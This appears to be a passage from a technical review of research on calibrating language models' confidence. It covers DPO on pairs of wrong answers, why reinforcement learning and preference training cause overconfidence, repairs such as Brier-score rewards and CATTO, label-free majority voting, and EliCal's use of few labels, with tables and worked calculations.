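In practice, some of the sampled answers will be right, and there is no reason to throw them away if someone can identify them. Yao and colleagues also trained on right-over-wrong pairs and on a half-and-half mixture of the two kinds. They left out biographies, so the averages cover three tasks:

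| Training pairs (Llama-3-8B's own answers) | ECE, Crosswords | ECE, commonsense | ECE, shortest path | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.235 | 0.053 | 0.649 | – |
| Wrong-over-wrong, order-checked | 0.096 | 0.049 | 0.493 | −0.100 |
| Half and half, order-checked | 0.065 | 0.057 | 0.493 | −0.107 |
| Right-over-wrong only | 0.079 | 0.029 | 0.652 | −0.059 |

The mixture gave the best calibration of any training set, with an average improvement of 0.107. Wrong-over-wrong pairs alone gave 0.100 on the same three tasks, and a difference of 0.007 is far too small to be meaningful on tests of this size. The 0.094 average for wrong-over-wrong pairs also includes biographies, so it isn't directly comparable with the mixture's result.

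The mixture's shortest-path result is also suspicious. Its ECE (0.493), accuracy (0.179) and closeness score (0.806) are identical to those for wrong-over-wrong pairs alone. This could be chance, but a copying error seems more likely. The three other mixtures made from the model's own answers had ECEs between 0.549 and 0.667 on this task. If the mixture's true ECE is in that range, the average improvement was between about 0.05 and 0.09.

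Yao and colleagues suggest that preference training usually harms calibration because the data lack wrong-over-wrong pairs. Their results give this only limited support, since training on right-over-wrong pairs alone also improved ECE on average. By contrast, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that DPO made a small Qwen model's calibration worse. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, right-over-wrong pairs were clearly better than wrong-over-wrong pairs for accuracy, raising it by an average of 13 percentage points when the pairs were made from all three models' answers.

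To test transfer, Yao and colleagues evaluated the commonsense-trained model on HellaSwag, another commonsense test, and the shortest-path-trained model on maximum-flow problems, which ask how much can pass through a network. ECE fell by an average of 0.029 over all training sets, and accuracy barely changed.

Order-checked training had its clearest effect on maximum-flow problems. With Llama-3-8B's own answers, ECE fell from 0.663 to 0.567 while accuracy went from 6.9% to 6.6%. The improvement must have come from lower confidence, because the model solved no more problems than before. On HellaSwag, where the model was already right 74% of the time, ECE rose slightly, from 0.089 to 0.098. Lowering confidence helps a badly overconfident model, but a developer without labels can't tell how far to lower it.

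### What a task without labels would change

Step 2 used labels to keep right answers out of the training pairs. Without labels, some pairs would include them. On the shortest-path task, the original model was right 14.2% of the time, so about a quarter of random pairs would contain one right answer and one wrong one (2 × 0.142 × 0.858 = 0.24, if the answers to a question were independent). Unless the judge recognized the right answer in such a pair, the model would learn to prefer the wrong one.

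Labels probably improved the choice of training settings too. Yao and colleagues chose the settings for each main experiment from a grid of 81 combinations, using a validation set with known answers. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to these choices. A developer without labels could still try the same combinations but would have no good way to tell which worked best.

GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama-3-8B, supplied every ranking used for training except the oracle's, so the experiments show that a strong model's judgements can improve a weak one. The developer of a frontier model has no stronger model to use as a judge, and GPT-4o ranked its own commonsense mistakes poorly, which is a bad sign for self-judgement. Ranking wrong answers by frequency or token probability doesn't require a stronger model. Yao and colleagues measured the accuracy of both methods but didn't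 train on the resulting rankings in the main experiments.

Each task had 380 or 625 questions, and only about a tenth of them were used for testing, or 38 for shortest paths and about 63 for each of the other tasks. The model apparently answered each test question ten times, which makes the averages steadier but is much less informative than testing it on ten times as many questions. With so few questions, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between rankings are weak evidence that one is better than another.

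The model also remained too badly calibrated on the hardest task for anyone to rely on its confidence. After the best training on its own answers, it found the shortest path 18% of the time and had an ECE of 0.493, which means its average confidence could have been as high as 67%. The lowest ECE on that task in any of the wrong-over-wrong experiments was 0.474.

The method's results are least encouraging on the tasks closest to expert work. Yao and colleagues also tested it on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and SciBench, a set of university-level science problems. Neither has an obvious measure of how wrong an answer is.

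| Training pairs | MedMCQA: accuracy | MedMCQA: ECE | SciBench: accuracy | SciBench: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.566 | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.634 |
| Own answers, widest half | 0.565 | 0.111 | 0.095 | 0.607 |
| Own answers, widest tenth | 0.550 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.660 |
| Three models' answers, widest half | 0.548 | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.591 |
| Three models' answers, widest tenth | 0.553 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.688 |

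Accuracy fell in seven of the eight cases, and ECE rose in some and fell in others. A likely reason is that "less wrong" has no clear meaning for many of these questions. When a diagnosis question has three wrong options, each a different disease, a judge may have no sensible basis for preferring one to another. However, these experiments used only scores, so they don't show whether order-checked comparisons would have done better.

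The method's success also depends on the training algorithm. On the shortest-path task, Yao and colleagues replaced DPO with four related algorithms, without tuning their settings. One collapsed in all six experiments, another collapsed in four, and the other two left the model worse than before training. The pairs are probably too noisy for algorithms that respond strongly to individual mistakes.

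### Later work on learning from weak answers

No one seems to have published a replication of the calibration result yet. Later researchers have pursued the other half of the idea, that a model can become more accurate by learning from answers that are not good in themselves.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the useful signal is the difference in quality between two answers, and that neither has to be better than what the model being trained could already produce. The paper lists the work of Yao and colleagues among its closest predecessors.

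Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this to reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta*. They made preference pairs by ranking a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions above a 3-billion-parameter model's, without using a judge or an answer key to check them. DPO on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B's mathematics about as much as DPO on verified right and wrong solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Nemotron-8B got worse when it was trained simply to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions, so the gain must have come from the contrast between the answers.

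Another experiment compared four kinds of pairs drawn from the same 3,500 mathematics problems. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% before training. Training on pairs with a right answer preferred to a wrong one raised its score to 73.0%, while training on pairs of two wrong answers raised it to 71.9%, the smallest gain of the four. On science questions outside the training data, the models trained on these two kinds of pairs scored 57.3% and 57.1%, respectively.

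Even training on pairs that prefer a wrong answer to a right one improved mathematics accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns largely from the quality of the reasoning, which can be better in the solution with the wrong final answer. The gains are small, but they suggest that higher accuracy after training on wrong-over-wrong pairs doesn't prove that the model has learned which answers are closer to the truth. Higher accuracy is even weaker evidence about calibration, which these mathematics and science experiments weren't designed to test.

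In an earlier study, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) worked on mathematics problems whose final answers could be checked automatically. Ordinary DPO on right and wrong solutions largely stopped improving as they added problems. They did much better by finding the step at which a wrong solution became unrecoverable and training the model to avoid it. This helped about as much as using eight times more data with right solutions. To find the step, they had the model complete the solution from different points and checked which completions still reached the right answer, which can't be done on a task without an answer key.

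## How preference training and reinforcement learning distort confidence, and the repairs

Most researchers describe preference training and reinforcement learning as causes of overconfidence, and their explanation starts with what these methods optimize. However, Yao and colleagues found that DPO on pairs of wrong answers lowered ECE.

### Matching frequencies or maximizing reward

Suppose a model sees 100 medical cases that look identical to it. Diagnosis A is right in 70 of them and diagnosis B in the other 30. Let p be the probability the model assigns to A.

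Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning use maximum likelihood, which means they look for the probabilities that make the correct answers in the data as likely as possible. Here they maximize

0.7 × log p + 0.3 × log(1 − p)

which peaks at p = 0.7, the observed frequency. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one maximizes the average reward instead:

0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

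This keeps rising until p = 1.

| | Maximum likelihood | Reward maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of sampled answers | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Average confidence in sampled answers | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The first model is calibrated because its A answers have 70% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and its B answers have 30% confidence and are right 30% of the time. The second model is more accurate because it never gives the less likely diagnosis, but it is overconfident by 30 points. Every reward was correct, so better labels wouldn't have prevented the overconfidence.

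*Know When You're Wrong* draws this contrast in general terms. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a related result, that the optimum for a single question can put all the probability on one correct response. Full confidence in a right answer is justified, but they argue that harm arises when the model is just as certain about a similar question that has a different answer.

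Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. In the example, the odds of A at the optimum are then the starting odds times exp(0.4/β). If the model starts at p = 0.7, it ends at 0.78 with β = 1 and at 0.99 with β = 0.1. The reinforcement learning experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* used β = 0.001, which is far too small to keep the example's optimum away from certainty.

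### What preference pairs and reward models add

DPO is also a form of maximum likelihood, but it fits the probability that one answer is preferred to another, which is different from the probability that an answer is right. Suppose people compare A with B many times and prefer A in 70% of cases. The DPO loss is lowest when

β × log(change in the odds of A against B) = log(0.7/0.3)

With β = 0.1, the odds have to grow by a factor of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A model that starts with 70% confidence in A ends with 99.99%.

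Most training sets contain each pair only once, with a single label, so there is no contrary label to stop the gap from widening. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) explains that DPO keeps widening the gap until its estimated preference probability reaches 1, which no finite gap achieves. A variant called conservative DPO uses soft labels, such as 0.7 in place of 1, and stops when the estimate matches the label. But by the calculation above, the model is nearly certain of A at that point.

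But as the shortest-path example showed, both answers in a pair can lose probability to others, so DPO doesn't have to raise confidence overall.

Reward models can directly raise the confidence a language model states. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to get high scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of the same answer and appended a random confidence from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models they tested consistently scored the copy with the higher number above the other, even when the answer had lost the original comparison. A language model trained on such scores can raise its score just by stating high confidence.

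A reward for correctness alone has no such bias, but it doesn't discourage overconfidence either. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the reward for a wrong answer is the same whether the model states 10% or 99% confidence.

### Calibration before and after training

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a correctness reward and tested it on the training task and on others. *CATTO* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B with DPO and tested it the same way. The table adds results from Ma and colleagues, who used Qwen3-8B, and from *Know When You're Wrong*, which used Qwen3-4B. "RL" means reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, and the figures are averages where a study used several datasets.

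| Study and training | Test questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, RL, token probabilities | mathematics | 49.0 → 60.4 | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues, RL, verbalized confidence | mathematics | 46.4 → 57.4 | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Damani and colleagues, RL on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7 → 63.0 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
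| Damani and colleagues, RL on HotpotQA | six other datasets | 53.3 → 53.9 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| *Know When You're Wrong*, RL | training tasks | 78.2 → 80.6 | 0.163 → 0.135 | 0.806 → 0.809 |
| *Know When You're Wrong*, DPO | training tasks | 78.2 → 81.3 | 0.163 → 0.117 | 0.806 → 0.785 |
| Parikh and colleagues, DPO | same dataset as training | 68.2 → 70.0 | 0.251 → 0.250 | not given |
| Parikh and colleagues, DPO on MMLU | five other datasets | 28.0 → 32.1 | 0.258 → 0.279 | not given |

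ECE fell or stayed the same on the kinds of questions used in training, but rose on other questions, where accuracy improved less or confidence rose more. Ranking got worse in most comparisons that measured it. *Know When You're Wrong* says that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but in its own results ECE fell for both, and AUROC fell only for DPO.

ECE can fall even when a model's stated confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, rewarding only correctness. It then answered 63% of questions correctly, with an ECE and Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get these scores if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. The results on the six other datasets also match a constant 100% confidence. Damani and colleagues asked for confidence only at test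 time, so the change was a side effect of training for correctness.

Ma and colleagues also note that ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, so they report a second measure that counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. By that measure, overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities and fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for verbalized confidence. Their printed formula cannot give a value above ECE, yet 0.362 is above the ECE of 0.248. They may have averaged over only the overconfident groups.

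The results on questions outside the training set matter most for hard tasks. Developers can reward correctness only where they can check answers, so tasks without reliable labels will usually be outside that set.

### Teaching the reward model about confidence

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs that need preference labels but no correctness labels. One fine-tunes the reward model on synthetic pairs that differ only in stated confidence. For a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r, the loss is

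−log σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) − log σ(R(r, low) − R(r, high))

where R(c, high) is the reward for the preferred answer with a high confidence score attached. The reward model learns to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The answers come from existing preference data, filtered to keep pairs with a clear difference in quality, and the confidence scores are random numbers.

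The other repair leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and adjusts the result:

adjusted reward = R + 2 × (R − R̄) × (s − 0.5)

Here R is the bare answer's reward, R̄ is a running average of rewards and s is the stated confidence. If the average is 1, an answer with a reward of 1.5 gets an adjusted reward of 1.9 when the model states 0.9 and 1.2 when it states 0.2. An answer with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.1 when the model states 0.9 and 0.8 when it states 0.2.

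In 2024, Leng and colleagues reported that both methods gave lower ECE than standard reinforcement learning for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On school mathematics, the first method reduced Llama-3-8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7.

However, neither method specifies the right level of confidence. The adjusted reward is linear in s, so the best strategy is to state 1 when an answer will probably score above average and 0 otherwise. The average also depends on the model's own answers, so on a task where nearly all of them are wrong, many will still score above average, and the method will reward high confidence in them. The synthetic pairs have a similar problem because a preferred answer can be wrong.

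### Adding a calibration term to DPO

CATTO adds a penalty to the DPO loss for each token of an answer:

penalty = z × (1 − c) + (1 − z) × c

where c is the model's probability for its most likely token and z is the probability that this token is correct. Since z is unknown, Parikh and colleagues estimate it from the gap between the probability of the correct token and that of its strongest rival:

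estimate of z = σ(p_correct − p_rival)

The full loss is the DPO loss plus λ times the average penalty on the preferred and rejected answers. The penalty on the rejected answer uses 1 − z in place of the estimate z. The method therefore needs the correct answer to every training question as well as preference pairs.

Parikh and colleagues prove that the average penalty, computed with the true outcomes, is an upper limit on ECE, but lowering the penalty doesn't always lower ECE. If a token is right 70% of the time, raising its confidence from 0.7 to 1 lowers the average penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 but raises ECE from 0 to 0.30. A squared penalty would avoid this flaw, because the same change would raise it from 0.21 to 0.30.

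Even so, CATTO had the lowest average ECE of the methods tested. The table shows averages over five classification and multiple-choice datasets. The method in the third row uses the same estimate of z in a standard cross-entropy loss.

| Training | ECE, same dataset as training (%) | ECE, trained on MMLU and tested elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.1 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 25.0 | 27.9 |
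| DPO with cross-entropy | 22.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with CATTO | 21.2 | 22.2 |

CATTO improved on DPO by about 4 points on the training datasets and 6 on others, and average accuracy rose slightly. It may work despite the flaw partly because the penalty reduces confidence when the model's preferred token is wrong. The remaining error is severe, between 15% and 26% on the individual training datasets.

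A fitted temperature might do better with much less compute. Temperature scaling reduced the fine-tuned model's average ECE only to 24.2%, but it also changed accuracy, which ordinary temperature scaling can't do. Parikh and colleagues used greedy decoding for the other baselines but not for this one, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better.

### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

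Maximum likelihood pulls probabilities toward observed frequencies, so *Know When You're Wrong* applies another round of it after reinforcement learning. For questions that require a written answer, the procedure is:

1. Sample the model's own answers to questions with known answers.
2. Keep a right answer to each question as training text.
3. Make further examples from a mixture of right and wrong answers, each followed by the question "Is this answer correct?" and the correct reply, Yes or No.
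4. Train the model to reproduce all of these texts.

Steps 2 and 3 require correctness labels. For classification tasks, the procedure uses the original labels directly, and confidence is the model's probability for the chosen class. For written answers, confidence is P(True) in Yes-or-No form.

Training on the model's own answers protects its accuracy. Training Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with a school mathematics dataset lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training it on its own correct solutions raised its accuracy to 94.6%.

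Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 over seven benchmark tasks, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. The change was largest on trivia questions without supporting documents, which were also the hardest. When the answers were sorted by confidence into ten equal groups, the fifth group had an average confidence of 1.00 and an accuracy of 45% before training, and an average confidence of 0.46 and an accuracy of 44% after.

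These results are excellent, but they don't show how well the repair transfers, because the training data included 5,000 examples per task from the same benchmarks. The mixture of right and wrong answers in step 3 also matters. If a model is right on 20% of some type of question and the developer trains it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, maximum likelihood would teach it to state 50% confidence.

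### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues instead change the reward during reinforcement learning. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

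In the medical example, answering A with 70% confidence scores 0.49 on average. Answering A with 100% confidence scores 0.40, and answering B with 30% confidence scores 0.09. The model will therefore always answer A but state 70% confidence. Its token probability for A can still go to 1, so the repair only applies to verbalized confidence.

Some proper scoring rules fail here. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right earns an expected reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

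The results below are for models trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs. In the second row, a separate model trained on correctness labels predicted whether the first model's answers were right.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
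| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brier-score reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Most of the gain came from the reward. When asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, the model trained only for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA, down from 0.37.

This version of HotpotQA may be unusually suitable for learning calibration because Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for each answer, so the model could often detect that information was missing. On mathematics, the Brier-score reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and the method needs a correctness label for every training question.

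Ma and colleagues found that the Brier-score reward can reduce accuracy on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, accuracy was 32.8% with this reward and 40.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On the easier MATH-500, the Brier-score reward gave slightly higher accuracy. The form of the reward may partly explain the drop on hard problems, because when the model's confidence is accurate, raising an answer's chance of success from 2% to 5% increases the expected reward by only 0.002, compared with 0.03 for a plain correctness reward. But the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gap amounts to about two problems.

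They attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration, arguing that raising accuracy makes an overconfident model even more confident. But their proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed while the model changes. In the same setting, an update that makes right answers more likely raises accuracy at least as much as it raises average confidence, so it doesn't widen the gap between them.

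Their repair, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization, rewards the solution tokens and the confidence-statement tokens separately. The confidence target combines the correctness of the given answer with the share of correct answers among several samples. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 60.8%, compared with 56.5% for the Brier-score reward, and ECE was 0.128 compared with 0.139. So most of the benefit was in accuracy. This method also needs correctness labels, because computing the share of correct answers requires checking every sample.

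### Training without correctness labels

Developers can use majority voting to train a model without reliable labels. The model answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the proxy label. The developer can then train the model with DPO, preferring answers that match the majority to those that don't, or with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each match.

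Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a single wrong answer otherwise. On the other 30, it gives the wrong answer 60% of the time. With enough samples, the vote is right on the first 70 questions and wrong on the rest. Training that succeeds completely makes the model give the majority answer every time:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
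| Accuracy of a single answer | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Average self-consistency | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Self-consistency minus accuracy | −0.02 | +0.30 |

Accuracy improves by 16 points, but the model goes from slightly underconfident to severely overconfident. Before training, split votes indicated that an answer might be wrong. Afterwards, the model repeats its mistakes as consistently as its right answers, so agreement among its answers no longer helps tell them apart. The developer could have gained at least as much accuracy without the training by taking a vote on each question.

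*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of error, in which the model's most common answer is wrong, from errors caused by taking too few samples. More samples correct only the second kind. On one of the 30 questions where the model favours the wrong answer, the right answer wins the majority vote about 32% of the time with 5 samples, 21% with 15 and 2% with 101. The paper's method gives less weight to votes that could easily have gone the other way, but a large majority for a wrong answer still looks reliable.

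The model's own certainty can also serve as the reward. One version, called self-certainty, measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform and averages this over the response:

self-certainty = (1/L) Σₜ KL(uniform ‖ model's probabilities at token t)

where L is the number of tokens and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With two possible tokens, it is 0 for an even split, 0.51 for 90–10 and 1.61 for 99–1, and it grows without limit as the model approaches certainty. The formula contains nothing about the answer's correctness. A model trained this way learns to be confident, so its confidence afterwards is poor evidence that it is right.

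Results differ on how quickly these rewards fail. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model specialized for mathematics remained stable on mathematics with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. A general model of the same size collapsed on science questions with both rewards. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that training with self-certainty alone led to template responses of about 100 tokens, regardless of the question. But in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), self-certainty stayed stable without improving much, while majority voting and several other certainty rewards collapsed sooner with 16 or more samples per question.

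*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more favourable to majority voting and tries to explain when it can replace verified answers. It also cites evidence that models can improve when trained with spurious rewards, or because they have already seen the test questions. Better accuracy after training on majority votes therefore doesn't prove that the votes were right, and as the example shows, it can come with much worse calibration.

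### Confidence from comparing questions

Another label-free approach leaves the model unchanged and asks it which of two questions it is more confident of answering correctly. A model that states 95% confidence in everything may still be able to make this comparison. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) treats the questions as players in a tournament:

1. Show the model pairs of questions and record which one it is surer about.
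2. Give each question a score that best explains its wins and losses. In the Bradley–Terry model, question i beats question j with probability exp(sᵢ)/(exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)), where sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores.
3. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

The paper also tests Elo ratings, the chess system that updates scores after each comparison and changes them more after an upset than after an expected result. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) uses Elo ratings for programming questions and compares every possible pair, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 questions.

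The rescaled scores lie between 0 and 1, but they are not probabilities. For example, if three questions have scores of 2, 0.5 and −1, rescaling turns these into 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding an easy question with a score of 5 lowers the first two to 0.5 and 0.25, although the model hasn't changed. Even if all the questions are too hard for the model, the one with the highest score still gets a 1. Comparisons between questions, like DPO's comparisons between answers, give a ranking but don't show how likely any answer is to be correct, so calibrating confidence still requires correctness labels.

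### Why DPO on wrong answers could still lower ECE

Yao and colleagues' result is less unusual than it first appears. The table compares their best experiment on Llama-3-8B's own answers with the other two DPO experiments. Each experiment tested the model on the kinds of tasks used to train it.

| | Yao and colleagues | *Know When You're Wrong* | Parikh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | two wrong answers, ranked by GPT-4o | right answer over a wrong or empty one | answers with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 |
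| Average ECE | 0.378 → 0.284 | 0.163 → 0.117 | 0.251 → 0.250 |
| Change in accuracy | +4.1 points | +3.1 points | +1.8 points |
| Confidence measure | token probabilities over the whole response | class probabilities or P(True) | probability of the answer label |

ECE didn't rise in any of the three, and accuracy improved in all of them. Llama-3-8B also started with the largest error, so it had the most room to improve.

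But higher accuracy explains less than half of Llama-3-8B's improvement. The rest seems to come from lower confidence, which one wouldn't predict from DPO widening the gap between two answers.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, DPO also lowered average confidence on trivia questions without documents, from about 0.72 to 0.53, while accuracy stayed near 54%. This probably happened because the training pairs included correct and incorrect judgements of the model's own answers, so the model was trained directly on when to say No. The wrong-over-wrong pairs did not include this information.

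One possible explanation is that both answers in those pairs lost probability to other answers. Another is that training made the wording of the model's reasoning less predictable, which would lower the average token probability without affecting the model's assessment of its answers.

Noise in the rankings might also have limited the gap, since contradictory labels on similar pairs keep DPO from widening it indefinitely. But the half of the pairs with the widest score differences were about as noisy as the order-checked pairs, and confidence didn't fall after training on them. Why only the order-checked pairs lowered confidence remains unexplained. To find out, researchers would need to train on both sets with several random seeds, track the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and measure P(True) and verbalized confidence as well as token probabilities.

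## Combining a few reliable labels with cheaper supervision

Signals such as agreement can rank a model's answers, but measuring how often the highest-ranked ones are right requires correctness labels. A small number of labels may be enough. If the ranked answers are split into five groups, 100 labels per group give an estimate of each group's accuracy with a standard error of at most 0.05. This suggests using unlabelled questions to train a model to rank answers by reliability, and a small labelled set to convert the ranking into probabilities.

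### EliCal: half a million questions and a thousand labels

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a method called Elicitation-Then-Calibration (EliCal). EliCal predicts confidence from the question alone, before the model writes an answer. Training keeps the language model's own weights fixed and changes only a small set of added weights and a linear layer that turns the model's hidden state at the end of the question into a confidence ĉ.

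1. Collect unlabelled questions. Ni and colleagues used 567,647 from five sets of factual questions.
2. Have the model answer each question once without random sampling, then 20 more times with it. The target c is the share of the 20 answers that mean the same as the first one.
3. Train the added weights to minimize the average squared error over all N questions:

   loss = (1/N) Σ (ĉ(q) − c(q))²

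4. Take 1,000 questions with known answers and replace the target with the share of the 20 sampled answers that are right. **This step uses the correctness labels.**
5. Continue training the same weights on these questions with the same loss.

If 14 of the 20 answers agree with the first one but only 9 of the 20 are right, the target is 0.70 in the first stage and 0.45 in the second.

The first stage requires about 12 million responses. But two random samples per question would be enough, because AUROC after both stages was 0.844 with either 2 or 20 samples. As in BASC, the noise in individual targets averages out over many questions.

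Ni and colleagues released the data as HonestyBench, which also has about 38,000 test questions from the same five sources and 33,000 from five others. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Correctness labels | AUROC, same sources | AUROC, other sources | ECE, same sources | ECE, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency from 20 samples | none | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
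| EliCal, first stage only | none | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| EliCal, both stages | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Labels only | all 567,647 | 0.862 | 0.858 | not given | not given |

EliCal's headline result is an AUROC of 0.844 with 0.18% of the labels, about 98% of the 0.862 reached with full labelling. Random guessing already scores 0.5, which is 58% of the fully labelled result. Measured as improvement over random guessing, EliCal reaches 95% of the fully labelled result. For Llama-3-8B, the same adjustment lowers the published figure from 95.5% to 89%.

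EliCal also calibrated the model better than training on the same 1,000 labels alone. Its ECE was a third as high on questions from the training sources and half as high on questions from other sources. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions of which the model answered only 13% correctly, EliCal's ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.21 for self-consistency. A temperature-scaling method called Thermometer also had a low average ECE on the training sources, 0.06, but its AUROC was 0.595. Thermometer had mostly lowered the confidence of every answer toward the average accuracy.

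The label count understates how many labels Ni and colleagues used, because they chose which version of each trained model to keep by its results on the labeled test questions from the same five sources. A developer with only 1,000 labels couldn't do this. The labels-only method had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods is still fair.

### Whether the labels only set the scale

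If the 1,000 labels had only rescaled the first stage's confidence without changing its order, AUROC would have stayed at 0.712. It rose to 0.844, so the labels also improved the ranking. The improvement varies greatly between question sets:

| AUROC on questions from | First stage only | 1,000 labels only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.862 | 0.688 | 0.875 |
| Natural Questions | 0.779 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
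| HotpotQA | 0.773 | 0.743 | 0.845 |
| ParaRel | 0.621 | 0.786 | 0.843 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.544 | 0.762 | 0.821 |

On TriviaQA, agreement already ranks the answers well, and labels add little to the ranking. On 2WikiMultihopQA, agreement is barely better than chance, presumably because the model often repeats its mistakes, so most of the useful information comes from the labels.

This is encouraging because label-free methods can't detect repeated mistakes. A few hundred labels can expose such mistakes if they follow a pattern visible in the question. ParaRel's questions come from templates. If the sample was random, about 240 of the 1,000 labels were for ParaRel, which may be enough to learn which templates the model fails on. Research problems are far less alike, so a label for one may reveal little about another.

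The unlabelled stage also helped on unfamiliar questions. MMLU is multiple-choice, while the five other sources resemble the training data, since most use short factual questions based on Wikipedia. On MMLU, EliCal ranked answers better than training on labels alone did, even when both used all 567,647 labels.

The smallest number of labels Ni and colleagues tried was a thousand. A hospital could probably have specialists check that many answers to medical questions, but FrontierMath has fewer than a thousand problems.

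### Labels from easier questions

Where experts can't label enough hard questions, developers could use easier ones. An early result made this look promising. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions, such as third- to fifth-grade science, and tested them on hard ones, such as eighth-grade science. They did the same with high-school and college problems and with puzzles that take few or many reasoning steps. Their measure was

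supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

If a model's accuracy on hard test questions is 50% without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, easy labels recover 80% of the gap, because they raise accuracy by 8 points and hard labels raise it by 10.

The recovered share was usually between 70% and 100% for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Easy labels could outperform hard ones when the hard ones cost more or contained more errors. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, in a way that doesn't depend on difficulty.

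The experiment measured accuracy. Calibration should transfer less well, because the correction a model needs changes with difficulty.

The straight line from the discussion of the hard-easy effect shows what happens. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, a model is overconfident by 0.15 on questions where its accuracy is 0.5. Suppose a developer labels those questions and corrects the model by subtracting 0.15 from its confidence everywhere:

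| Accuracy | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.15 | 0 |
| 0.2 | +0.30 | +0.15 |

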